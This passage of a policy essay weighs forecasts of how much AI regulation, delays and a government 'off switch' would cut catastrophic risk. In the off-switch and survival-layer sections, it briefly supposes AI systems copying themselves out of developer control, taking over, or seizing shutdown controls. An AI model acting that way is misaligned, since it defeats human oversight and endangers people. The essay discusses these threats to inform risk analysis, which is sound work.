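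In 2026, AI policy has often followed incidents or warnings. A House bill that would let the government shut down risky models came after a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). O'Brien writes that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. The workshop's participants likewise thought a moderate catastrophe would triple the chance of compute restrictions.

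An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a forecast. In 300 of 1,000 possible futures, AI turns out to be visibly dangerous, and a strict rule halves the risk of catastrophe from 40 percent to 20 percent. In the other 700, AI seems fairly safe, and the rule also halves the risk, from 4 percent to 2 percent. Governments adopt the rule in 200 of the dangerous futures but in only 50 of the safer ones.

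| | Futures with the rule | Catastrophes | Futures without the rule | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI visibly dangerous | 200 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| AI fairly safe | 50 | 1 | 650 | 26 |
| All futures | 250 | 41 | 750 | 66 |

If governments adopted the rule in all 1,000 futures, there would be 74 catastrophes, and if they never adopted it, there would be 148, so the rule lowers the risk from 14.8 to 7.4 percent. But a perfect forecaster would put the risk at 16.4 percent (41/250) if governments adopt the rule and 8.8 percent (66/750) if they don't, which makes the rule seem to almost double the risk.

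In this example, governments are more than nine times as likely to adopt the rule in the dangerous futures as in the others. Even if they were only three times as likely, as in the workshop's forecast, the estimated risk would be 12.1 percent with the rule and 13.6 percent without it. The rule would then appear to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, only a fifth of the true reduction.

The error can also flatter a rule, because a government that adopts one measure often adopts others. The workshop's figures contain an example. Participants gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance and API restrictions together with export controls a 5 percent chance, so in five of every seven cases with the first rule, the second would come too. Self-improvement has a 60 percent chance in those five cases and averages 67 percent over all seven. In the remaining two it must therefore be

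(7 × 67 − 5 × 60) / 2 = 84.5 percent

which is only 5.5 points below the 90 percent without API restrictions. Most of the apparent 23-point effect would come from worlds that also have export controls. With so few people answering, nobody should rely on the 84.5, but the 23 points are clearly not a safe estimate of what API restrictions would do alone.

### Questions that would measure the effect

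A known solution for bets on conditional forecasts is to make the decision at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die and letting a coin toss decide the policy only if the die lands on 20. On any other roll, bettors get their money back and the government chooses the policy itself. This works because the result of a coin toss isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. A government is unlikely to decide on a limit to AI research this way.

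A survey can get much of the same benefit by describing a chance event. It might ask forecasters to suppose that in March 2027 the Senate is evenly split on a cap on training compute, and that one senator with no strong view misses the vote because of a cancelled flight. Forecasters would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2046 if the cap passes and if it fails. The two futures are the same until the vote, so a careful forecaster has no reason to assume that one was already more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a similar idea for election betting, in which bets count only if the result is very close. A law that passes by one vote may not last, so the question should also specify how long the cap stays in force.

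Another method is to ask forecasters about the rule separately at each level of danger. In the example above, they would answer 40 percent without the rule and 20 percent with it for visibly dangerous AI, and 4 and 2 percent for safer AI, which would make it clear that they expect the rule to halve the risk at both levels. The epidemic survey similarly specified how many amateurs could make a virus before it introduced the safeguards.

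The fixed condition has to describe the world before the rule takes effect. Suppose a survey asked about a compute cap and told forecasters to assume rapid progress by 2030 both with and without it. The cap is supposed to prevent rapid progress, so this assumption would exclude most of the cap's effect. Holding the speed of progress fixed would be much more reasonable for a rule on applications, such as a ban on publishing model weights.

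Better wording would not make the answers checkable, because only one of the two futures will happen. The 2022 tournament faced a similar problem with forecasts for 2100, so it partly rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. That method could also work for imaginary votes, but it rewards knowing other people's opinions, which may have little to do with being right. Among the tournament's AI experts, the five who best predicted others' answers put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 0.5 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent for all 30.

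## Rules that arrive only between 2036 and 2046

Governments have so far adopted few strict rules on AI. If strict rules come only in 10 to 20 years, their effect depends on how much of the danger is still ahead then.

### A rule in 2036

Suppose the cumulative hazard from now to 2046 is 0.2, which gives a risk of 18.1 percent, and that a rule halves the hazard from the day it takes effect. A rule that took effect today would lower the risk to 9.5 percent, a fall of 8.6 points. The fall from a rule that takes effect in 2036 depends on how the hazard is divided between the decade before that year and the decade after it.

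| Timing of the hazard | Hazard before 2036 | Hazard after 2036, without the rule | Hazard after 2036, with the rule | Risk to 2046 with the rule | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths before 2036 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 16.5% | 1.7 |
| Even | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13.9% | 4.2 |
| Four fifths after 2036 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 11.3% | 6.8 |

A ten-year delay therefore leaves between a fifth and four fifths of the benefit. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, each year of delay reduces the benefit by a little over 0.4 points.

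The loss from delay will be hard to see in 2036, because a government deciding then would compare only the risks still to come. If four fifths of the hazard has passed by then, the rule would lower the risk for the next decade from 3.9 to 2.0 percent. That would halve the risk, as it would have in 2026, but most of what the rule could have prevented would already be in the past.

A rule that takes effect in 2046 leaves the near-term risk at 18.1 percent. If the hazard from 2046 to 2100 is another 0.2, the rule lowers the long-term risk from 18.1 to 9.5 percent. The chance of reaching 2046 without a catastrophe is only 82 percent, so as seen from today, the rule lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 by 7.0 percentage points.

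### What companies do in anticipation

A rule can change behaviour before it takes effect. A company that expects a limit on risky systems in 2046 may start designing safer ones years earlier, because data centres and research programmes take a long time to change. It may also voluntarily limit its risky systems, hoping that politicians will drop the law.

But a distant deadline gives companies a reason to hurry. They could train the largest models they can afford before a cap on training takes effect, or publish weights before a ban on publishing them. Economists similarly worry that carbon taxes announced far in advance may lead oil field owners to pump faster while the tax is low.

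With a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, near-term risk would fall by 0.4 percentage points if companies prepared early for a 2046 rule and so cut the hazard by a tenth over the preceding five years. If they instead rushed ahead of the rule and raised the hazard by a fifth over those years, near-term risk would rise by 0.8 points. For a 2036 rule, the amount of rushing that would cancel the near-term benefit depends on how much of the danger comes early. If the hazard is constant, companies would have to double it from 2031 to 2036. If four fifths of the danger comes before 2036, raising the hazard by an eighth over the decade before the rule would be enough.

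All these percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real ones. A legislature can reduce the incentive to rush by applying the rule to existing models, or by setting a modest limit immediately and tightening it later.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human workers differ by more than twenty years.

| Group | Date of forecast | What has to happen | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
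|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace a company's human researchers | not given | 2027 | not given |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025 | 2030 | 2033 | not given |
| AI experts | April to May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

Lifland and colleagues report that the AI Futures Project's members also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The group's forecasts have changed quickly. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress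 about twice as fast as in the past. Less than three months before, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance that AI would already be speeding up progress this much at less than 4 percent.

The safety leaders were attending a 2026 summit on existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. They differed less on the year by which AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can automate nearly all jobs) would have an even chance of arriving. Almost three quarters chose 2035 or earlier, and nobody chose a year after 2045.

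This agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because people become leaders in AI safety partly because they expect dangerous AI fairly soon. One commenter on the results guessed that the invited circle represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. The commenter also complained that organisers had pointed invitees to memos arguing for some of the priorities the invitees then endorsed. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

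The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates in the table. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying the probability attached to each date by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median, 2047. The question also required most of the panel to agree that AGI existed, which could add some delay. But the safety leaders' definition was harder to meet in another respect, because it included physical work. Definitions therefore explain little of the 17-year gap between the two groups.

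Recent experience favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Progress could slow down, so an 18-month record can't settle whether 2033 or 2050 is right, but it is a reason to give the experts' later dates less weight.

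If the AI Futures Project is right, even a rule in 2036 would arrive years after the takeoff. It would probably also be late on the safety leaders' dates. On the experts' dates, it would have a more than 80% chance of arriving before AGI.

However, a catastrophe need not come at the same time as AGI. Even if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts imply that about half of the cumulative hazard to 2100 comes after 2050. If the hazard is constant between 2030 and 2050, about half of the hazard to 2046 comes after 2036. A rule that halved the hazard from 2036 on would lower near-term risk from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. People who expect the takeoff either to cause a catastrophe or to end the danger would see much less value in a rule that late.

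### Before the rule, after it, or much later

Rules on research and rules on applications lose their value at different times. In an invented example, the takeoff has a hazard of 0.15, and misuse adds 0.0025 a year throughout. A rule on research that takes effect in 2036 halves the takeoff's hazard if the takeoff has not happened yet, and a rule on applications halves misuse's yearly hazard from 2036 on.

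| Year of takeoff | Near-term risk without a rule | Fall from a rule on research | Fall from a rule on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18.1% | 0 points | 1.0 points |
| 2040 | 18.1% | 6.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 2055 | 4.9% | 0 points | 1.2 points |

**Advanced AI arrives before the rules.** In the Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes. A limit on research in 2036 could then restrain only further advances. Gan proves a version of this for pauses. If the monthly hazard has already exceeded a ceiling when a pause begins, no pause of any length can meet the requirement that the hazard always stay below that ceiling, because a pause cannot change earlier months.

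A rule that arrives during the takeoff can increase global risk if only one country adopts it. In Gan's two-country model, a monthly risk cap and a lag on research models both lower the leader's risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when capabilities are dangerous and a racing rival can catch up. Minimum shares of compute avoid this because they spread the delay over the whole period.

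Rules on applications keep some value after the takeoff, because people can misuse a powerful system for as long as they have access to it. That value could be larger than in the table if the takeoff makes misuse much easier. But it could be close to zero if the weights of dangerous models are already public, or if advanced AI has by then made defences against engineered viruses and cyberattacks very good.

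If takeoff happens in 2040, a research rule adopted in 2036 would still precede it, so arriving ten years late would lose none of the rule's benefit. Governments could gain from the wait if they used it to train inspectors and learn which measures work. A rule on applications would not cover systems that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control might begin, so the research rule would reduce risk far more in this case.

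**Advanced AI comes much later.** With a takeoff in 2055, a research rule does not lower near-term risk in this example. If it is still in force in 2055, it lowers the risk from the takeoff from 13.9 to 7.2 percent. But governments would have to maintain it for 19 years without seeing the danger it was meant to prevent, while cheaper chips and better algorithms made it harder to enforce. They might lose little by waiting to adopt the rule, provided they noticed in time that the takeoff was approaching. A rule on applications would prevent some misuse of ordinary systems from the start.

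A government that does not know which case it is in might therefore adopt rules on applications now and prepare research limits it can activate quickly. That would be a mistake if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, because the research limits would then be the urgent ones.

### McAleese's model of delay

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a project for a machine learning safety course, weighs the extra safety research that a delay allows against the other dangers people face while waiting for superintelligence.

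The model starts with a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. On these figures, the risk is 36 percent if superintelligence arrives in 2036 and 26 percent if it arrives in 2046.

For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. State risks, which build up over time, are small: about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural causes together. They add up to about 0.003 percent a year, about 1/300 of the risk that a year of safety research removes.

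Step risks from other new technologies matter more. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other foreseen and unforeseen technological dangers combine to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09 percent a year. A delay from 2036 to 2046 would then lower AI risk by 10 points and add just under one point of other risk.

McAleese also considered building superintelligence early so that it could protect people from these technologies, but hurrying leaves less time for safety research. He preferred to slow dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, though he doubted that countries would coordinate well enough. He also warned that after a delay, cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team.

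The argument depends mostly on risk falling by a steady one percentage point a year, and McAleese offered little support for that rate. He reasoned that researchers would solve the easy problems first, but that their growing numbers and better knowledge of what advanced AI will look like would make up for the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. He called the result a guess. A reviewer of the project was "very skeptical", because going from 2 to 1 percent halves the risk and ought to be much harder than going from 50 to 49. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated diminishing returns. The reviewer also questioned the assumption that safe superintelligence would remove all other existential risk.

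Suppose instead that each year of research removes 2 percent of whatever risk remains. The first year still takes the risk from 50 to 49 percent, but after 50 years it is 18 percent rather than zero, and the fifth decade of delay removes 4 points instead of 10. Waiting would still lower total risk for a long time, because each decade of delay adds only about one point of other risk. The objection therefore weakens the claim that research will solve the problem by a fixed date much more than it weakens the case for a delay of ten or twenty years.

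Counting only people already alive gives a very different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does this, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. Many of them would die during each year of waiting. On these assumptions, if the starting risk is 50 percent, neither a fall of one percentage point a year nor a fall of 2 percent of its current level a year would justify any wait.

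In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that waiting is worthwhile mainly when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate speed. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves too little if it is very slow. The best delay is usually less than ten years. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but he thought its consequences were worth working out.

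For many settings, the paper favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. On that view, a late rule might arrive at about the right time, but the government would need to recognise when to pause and be able to stop development at short notice.

### An off switch built in advance

Researchers at MIRI want governments to build an "off switch" now, even if governments never agree on when to use it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define the switch as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They want it to lead to a halt lasting years or decades, but because too few governments support that, they mainly ask governments to "preserve the option to halt". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes the switch as something to build first and perhaps use later.

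To build the switch, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, how to check what they are running, who may order a shutdown, and which laws allow it. The switch could have several levels, from stopping one dangerous system to stopping all frontier development. Barnett and Scher suggest the first version might cover only the United States.

They divide its use into three stages. The first deals with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. The second is a pause of months or years that gives governments time to negotiate. The last is a long moratorium that ends only when development can resume safely.

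Very little of this exists. In testimony to Canadian MPs, transcribed on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said that the world had neither the political will for a halt nor the means to verify one. Several large companies have agreed to show new AI tools to American authorities before release, but DW points out that the commitment is voluntary and does not require a kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that already lets businesses stop their own AI agents by blocking the agents' credentials. It also describes a 2024 proposal for chips that run only with a valid licence, which would be much closer to what MIRI has in mind.

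### If strict rules need an incident first

Preparation is most valuable if politicians will act only after something goes badly wrong. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord argued that people who are sceptical about international agreements today assume the danger will stay abstract, but that more capable systems could make it visible. An incident might make politicians willing to act long before governments could locate the chips or pass the laws.

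Suppose the total hazard to 2046 is again 0.2, of which 0.02 comes before a serious incident in 2036, 0.16 in the two years after it and 0.02 later. A rule that halves the hazard lowers near-term risk by only 0.8 percentage points if governments need those two years to prepare it, but by 6.8 points if they have already prepared it and can start it three months after the incident. If there is only an even chance that leaders would bring a prepared rule into force promptly, preparation still lowers the risk by about 3 points more than having no rule ready.

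The example assumes that the incident comes first and leaves time to react. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. If that happens, they thought it was as likely to happen before 2035 as after. That implies about a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035 and a 38 percent chance of none by 2050. If a government waits for one before limiting research, the takeoff may begin first.

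Some incidents could also lead governments to adopt the wrong rule. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. If AI caused a power grid to fail, politicians would be more likely to restrict AI in power grids than the training of frontier models. Barnett and Scher expect people to interpret the same warning differently, and worry that governments will fix the immediate fault and leave the underlying danger. They favor preparing emergency plans that cover both.

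The switch has dangers of its own. A false alarm could stop useful systems at great cost, and a government might use the power against rivals or critics. Hackers or an AI system with the wrong goals might seize the controls. Barnett and Scher think shared international control would make abuse less likely, but still rate the risk of a bad permanent political order as moderate. Companies might also take more risks if they relied on governments to stop them in time.

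An off switch built around today's chips could stop working if algorithms improve, as could a treaty that counts chips. Barnett and Scher also warn that more countries could learn to make their own chips. If powerful models spread widely enough, a global halt might become impossible. A switch completed in 2030 for use in 2040 would therefore need regular updates, and governments would have to start restricting the spread of the most dangerous models well before 2040.

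## Why the estimates differ so widely

Headline estimates of how much risk strict rules would remove range from less than one percentage point to almost 60. Part of that gap is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because researchers asked about different rules, disasters and time periods.

### The estimates side by side

All the risks "with the rule" below assume that governments adopt it. The share of hazard removed follows from the two risks.

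| Source and rule | Target | Outcome | Period | Risk without and with | Hazard removed | Method and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: closed weights, jailbreak protection, DNA screening | Applications and biotechnology | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 1.25% → 0.4% | 68% | Survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts |
| Saeri and colleagues: cost-effective measures against dangerous capabilities | Mixed, mostly not strict | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 21.5% → 12% | 47% | Delphi survey of 272 experts |
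| Metaculus workshop: API restrictions | Applications | AI agents improve their own software | — | 90% → 67% | 52% | Conditional forecasts by five or six people |
| Forecasting Research Institute: slow instead of rapid progress | No particular rule | AI kills over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | 5% → 1% | 80% | Survey of AI experts |
| AI Futures Project: monthly risk cap | Research | AI takeover | Takeoff of 18 months at full speed | 75% → 40% | 63% | Illustration by the group |
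| Gan: minimum shares of compute | Research | Loss of control | The same takeoff | 75% → 4 to 60% | 34 to 97% | Economic model, ten sets of assumptions |
| Greenblatt: Plan A instead of Plan D | Research, by treaty | AI takeover | — | 45% → 7% | 88% | One researcher's judgement |
| AI Futures Project: *AI 2040* | Research, by treaty | Total catastrophe | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | over 50% → 15% | over 76% | Judgement of the group's leader |
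| McAleese: superintelligence in 2046 instead of 2036 | Delay by any means | Existential catastrophe | When superintelligence arrives | 36% → 26% | 33% | One author's guess |

The EU's AI Act is missing because the Commission's review doesn't estimate catastrophic risk, and Herzog's paper is missing because it gives no figure for the risk with regulation.

The four rows from the AI Futures Project, Gan and Greenblatt can fairly be compared, since all of them concern AI taking control or something close to it. But they are not independent, because Gan started from the AI Futures Project's figures and Greenblatt contributed to *AI 2040*. McAleese's row can be compared with them too, but his starting risk already assumes 14 years of safety research.

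The remaining rows do not belong in that comparison. The epidemic survey and the Delphi study count events far smaller than a catastrophe, and an AI agent could improve its own software without harming anyone. The experts who compared slow with rapid progress were not asked about a law. Another problem with the workshop's figures is that governments may adopt API restrictions mainly in worlds that are already dangerous.

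In the rows on catastrophe, people disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about how much of the danger a rule would remove. Their starting risks range from 5 to 75 percent, a 27-fold difference in cumulative hazard. Leaving out Gan's range, the shares removed range from 33 to 88 percent, less than a threefold difference. Some of this agreement exists only because nearly everyone assumed that people would obey the rule.

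### Where the disagreement comes from

The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how large the risk would be without regulation. Answers in the survey of AI safety leaders ranged from 5 to 95 percent. A rule that removes 63 percent of the hazard would lower the risk by 3 percentage points for the lowest answer and by 28 for the highest.

One reason the estimates differ is uncertainty about how productive safety research is, which Gan calls the one number that nobody knows. If researchers learn at half the rate Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures, no policy in Gan's model can meet the monthly risk cap with a delay of a year or less. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator can use.

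Opinions about the starting risk and about safety research tend to go together, and their effects on the estimates partly cancel. Someone who thinks AI is very hard to make safe will probably give a high starting risk and expect little from extra research. In Gan's model, minimum shares of compute lower a 75 percent risk by 15 percentage points if research is a quarter as productive as the fitted rate. An optimist who starts from 10 percent and accepts the fitted rate would expect a fall of almost 9 points. The two would value the rule similarly despite disagreeing about both the risk and the research. The large figure, 59 points, requires a less common combination of beliefs, that AI is very dangerous and that a little more time would largely fix the problem.

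Most of the estimates don't account for incomplete coverage or compliance, so readers have to adjust for them. Greenblatt's figures imply that moving from Plan D to Plan A removes 88 percent of the hazard. If that reduction applied to only 70 percent of the dangerous activity, the risk would fall from 45 percent to about 21 percent instead of 7 percent.

Even people who agree about the danger disagree about when to act. When the AI Futures Project published its four options, some members thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. Slowing down before AI can automate coding mostly lengthens the period before the takeoff and lengthens the takeoff itself by less, so how much it helps depends on how much of the danger lies in each period.

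**Side effects** can turn the benefit of regulation into a harm, while the other four sources change only its size. Gan's monthly risk cap, for example, raises the risk under some assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibilities that a rival overtakes during the delay, a government abuses its new powers, or medical discoveries come too late for some patients.

### How the uncertainties multiply

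Suppose that coverage, compliance and effectiveness could each lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. None of these ranges is absurdly wide for a law that nobody has tried. The share of hazard removed is their product, so it runs from

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or from 3 to 73 percent. If all three are 0.6, the middle of the range, the rule removes 22 percent.

The estimate reaches either extreme only if all three factors are at the same end of their ranges. If every value in each range is equally likely and the factors are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that the share of risk removed is between roughly 9 and 37 percent. But the factors may not be independent. A government too weak to enforce a law probably also wrote it with gaps, which makes the extremes more likely.

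The starting risk then multiplies the uncertainty again. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

| Starting risk | Rule removes 3% of hazard | Rule removes 22% | Rule removes 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 8.7 | 43.7 |

The largest figure is more than 300 times the smallest, even though the table ignores timing and side effects. Two careful people could reach opposite corners of the table without either making a mistake. Settling any one question would leave most of the range in place. If everyone agreed that the starting risk is 25 percent, the benefit could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 17 percentage points.

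### What matters most for each kind of rule

The largest uncertainty about rules on applications is usually whether the danger exists. For example, the epidemic safeguards reduce risk much only if AI can help large numbers of amateurs make a virus. The next largest is whether the rules cover enough models, because open-weight models could make the AI safeguards useless.

Safety research matters much less here, because a filter or an order check works or fails from the day it starts, whatever researchers learn later. Timing also matters less, because each year of delay loses roughly that year's reduction in risk.

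The benefit of rules that slow research depends on what people do with the extra time. The value of a limit depends almost entirely on timing, because one that takes effect after the takeoff is too late to prevent most of the harm it was meant to avert. Rules are easier to apply at home, where a few companies own the large data centres, but a single rival abroad that they don't cover can undo much of the benefit.

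More laboratory trials like Active Site's, and more attempts to order forbidden DNA, would narrow the estimates for rules on applications. Narrowing the estimates for rules on research would require measuring how much a month of safety work reduces the danger from later models.

### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and argue that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

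Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

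No one has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often catastrophic impacts occur. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable law describes either.

The remaining disagreement comes from judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

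Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record would not help much either. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push the published estimates up.

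Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a number that even the forecaster cannot explain is not a reason. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The argument about track records is weaker than it looks. The figure of a hundred million questions comes from comparing forecasters who answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. By a rough calculation with the same scoring rule, about a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every event had a true chance below 1 percent. Such a test is feasible, but it would not solve the reference class problem, because skill at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies does not prove skill at predicting an AI takeover.

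Probably the best reply came from a reader who commented on the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or in Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to do good if it is high as well. A government that declines to act is behaving as if the risk were too low to justify the rule, and it cannot explain that estimate either.

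Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for most products, because their dangers fall mainly on people who choose to use them. It is less convincing when a few companies may be exposing everyone to a risk that most people never agreed to. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

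Another commenter pointed out that in every row of the table, the "risk without the rule" depends on how much safety work the forecaster assumes companies would do voluntarily. Companies work on making their AI systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, but two forecasters may assume very different amounts of this work. With asteroids, by contrast, it is clear what the risk would be if people did nothing.

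Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a law's cost-benefit analysis should not treat a figure such as 75 or 40 percent as a measurement, but their conclusion against restricting development does not follow from that.

Measures that make sense at almost any level of risk avoid much of the dispute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparatory steps, partly because a public backlash against AI might otherwise produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also favours building the ability to restrain AI, while accepting that new evidence could make restraint the worse choice. Few strict rules are this easy to defend, though compulsory screening of DNA orders comes closest because it also stops people who seek dangerous DNA without using AI.

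### Several ways to escape disaster

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to reverse the burden of proof. They ask how humanity might survive for the next few thousand years and find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
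- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a reason.

Each is a layer of protection, and disaster happens only if all four fail. If *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* are the chances that barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the earlier ones have failed, then

risk = (1 − t) × (1 − b) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

The philosophers work through the views of several imaginary people. The last column adds what each imaginary person should expect if a ban became 10 percentage points more likely to succeed.

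| View | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Fall if a ban is 10 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.25 points |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 2.7 points |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 6.8 points |
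| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |

The optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, so their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561 and their estimates of a ban's value differ by a factor of 729. Both are considering the same ban and the same 10 points, but a ban is worth little to someone who expects another layer to hold.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and think the risk is at least 5 percent. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not a loss of political control alone, so their definition of disaster is narrower than the definition of catastrophe used here. They also consider a far longer period, and a ban that has to hold for thousands of years is much harder to achieve than one that has to hold until 2046.

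Multiplying the failure chances of successive layers of protection gives the right risk only if people estimate each chance as though the earlier layers had already failed, which is difficult. Suppose there are four layers and two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easy to handle and each layer works 90 percent of the time. In the other, each layer works 10 percent of the time. Each layer's average chance of failure is then 50 percent, and someone who multiplies the four averages will get a risk of 6 percent. The true risk is 33 percent, because the layers tend to fail together.

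Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, raises the opposite worry that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the risk look too high. For example, many powerful AI systems might exist at once in a way that fits none of the four stories well. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one could add a layer for other stories. A layer with a 50 percent chance of working would halve every risk in the table.

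Other researchers instead list the steps that lead to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives by the chance that it takes over and the chance that it then proves misaligned or impossible to correct. If each of the four probabilities (arrival, takeover, misalignment and being impossible to correct) is 50 percent, the risk is about 19 percent, three times the moderate optimist's figure. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question can therefore get quite different estimates depending on the questions asked. But a list of steps may leave out other routes to disaster and so make the risk look too low.

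The four layers can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents are one of the likelier ways to get a ban. In one of their scenarios, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Similarly, a rule on applications that prevents medium-sized disasters might make a rule on research less likely.

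The philosophers conclude that some effort should go into using accidents to win support for a ban, and that people who take this seriously have some reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing products beforehand. It would be reckless to weaken safeguards on this basis, because real people would be harmed for a ban that might never come. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, as the philosophers note, and governments have not systematically banned the devices that cause it.

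### What a given reduction is worth

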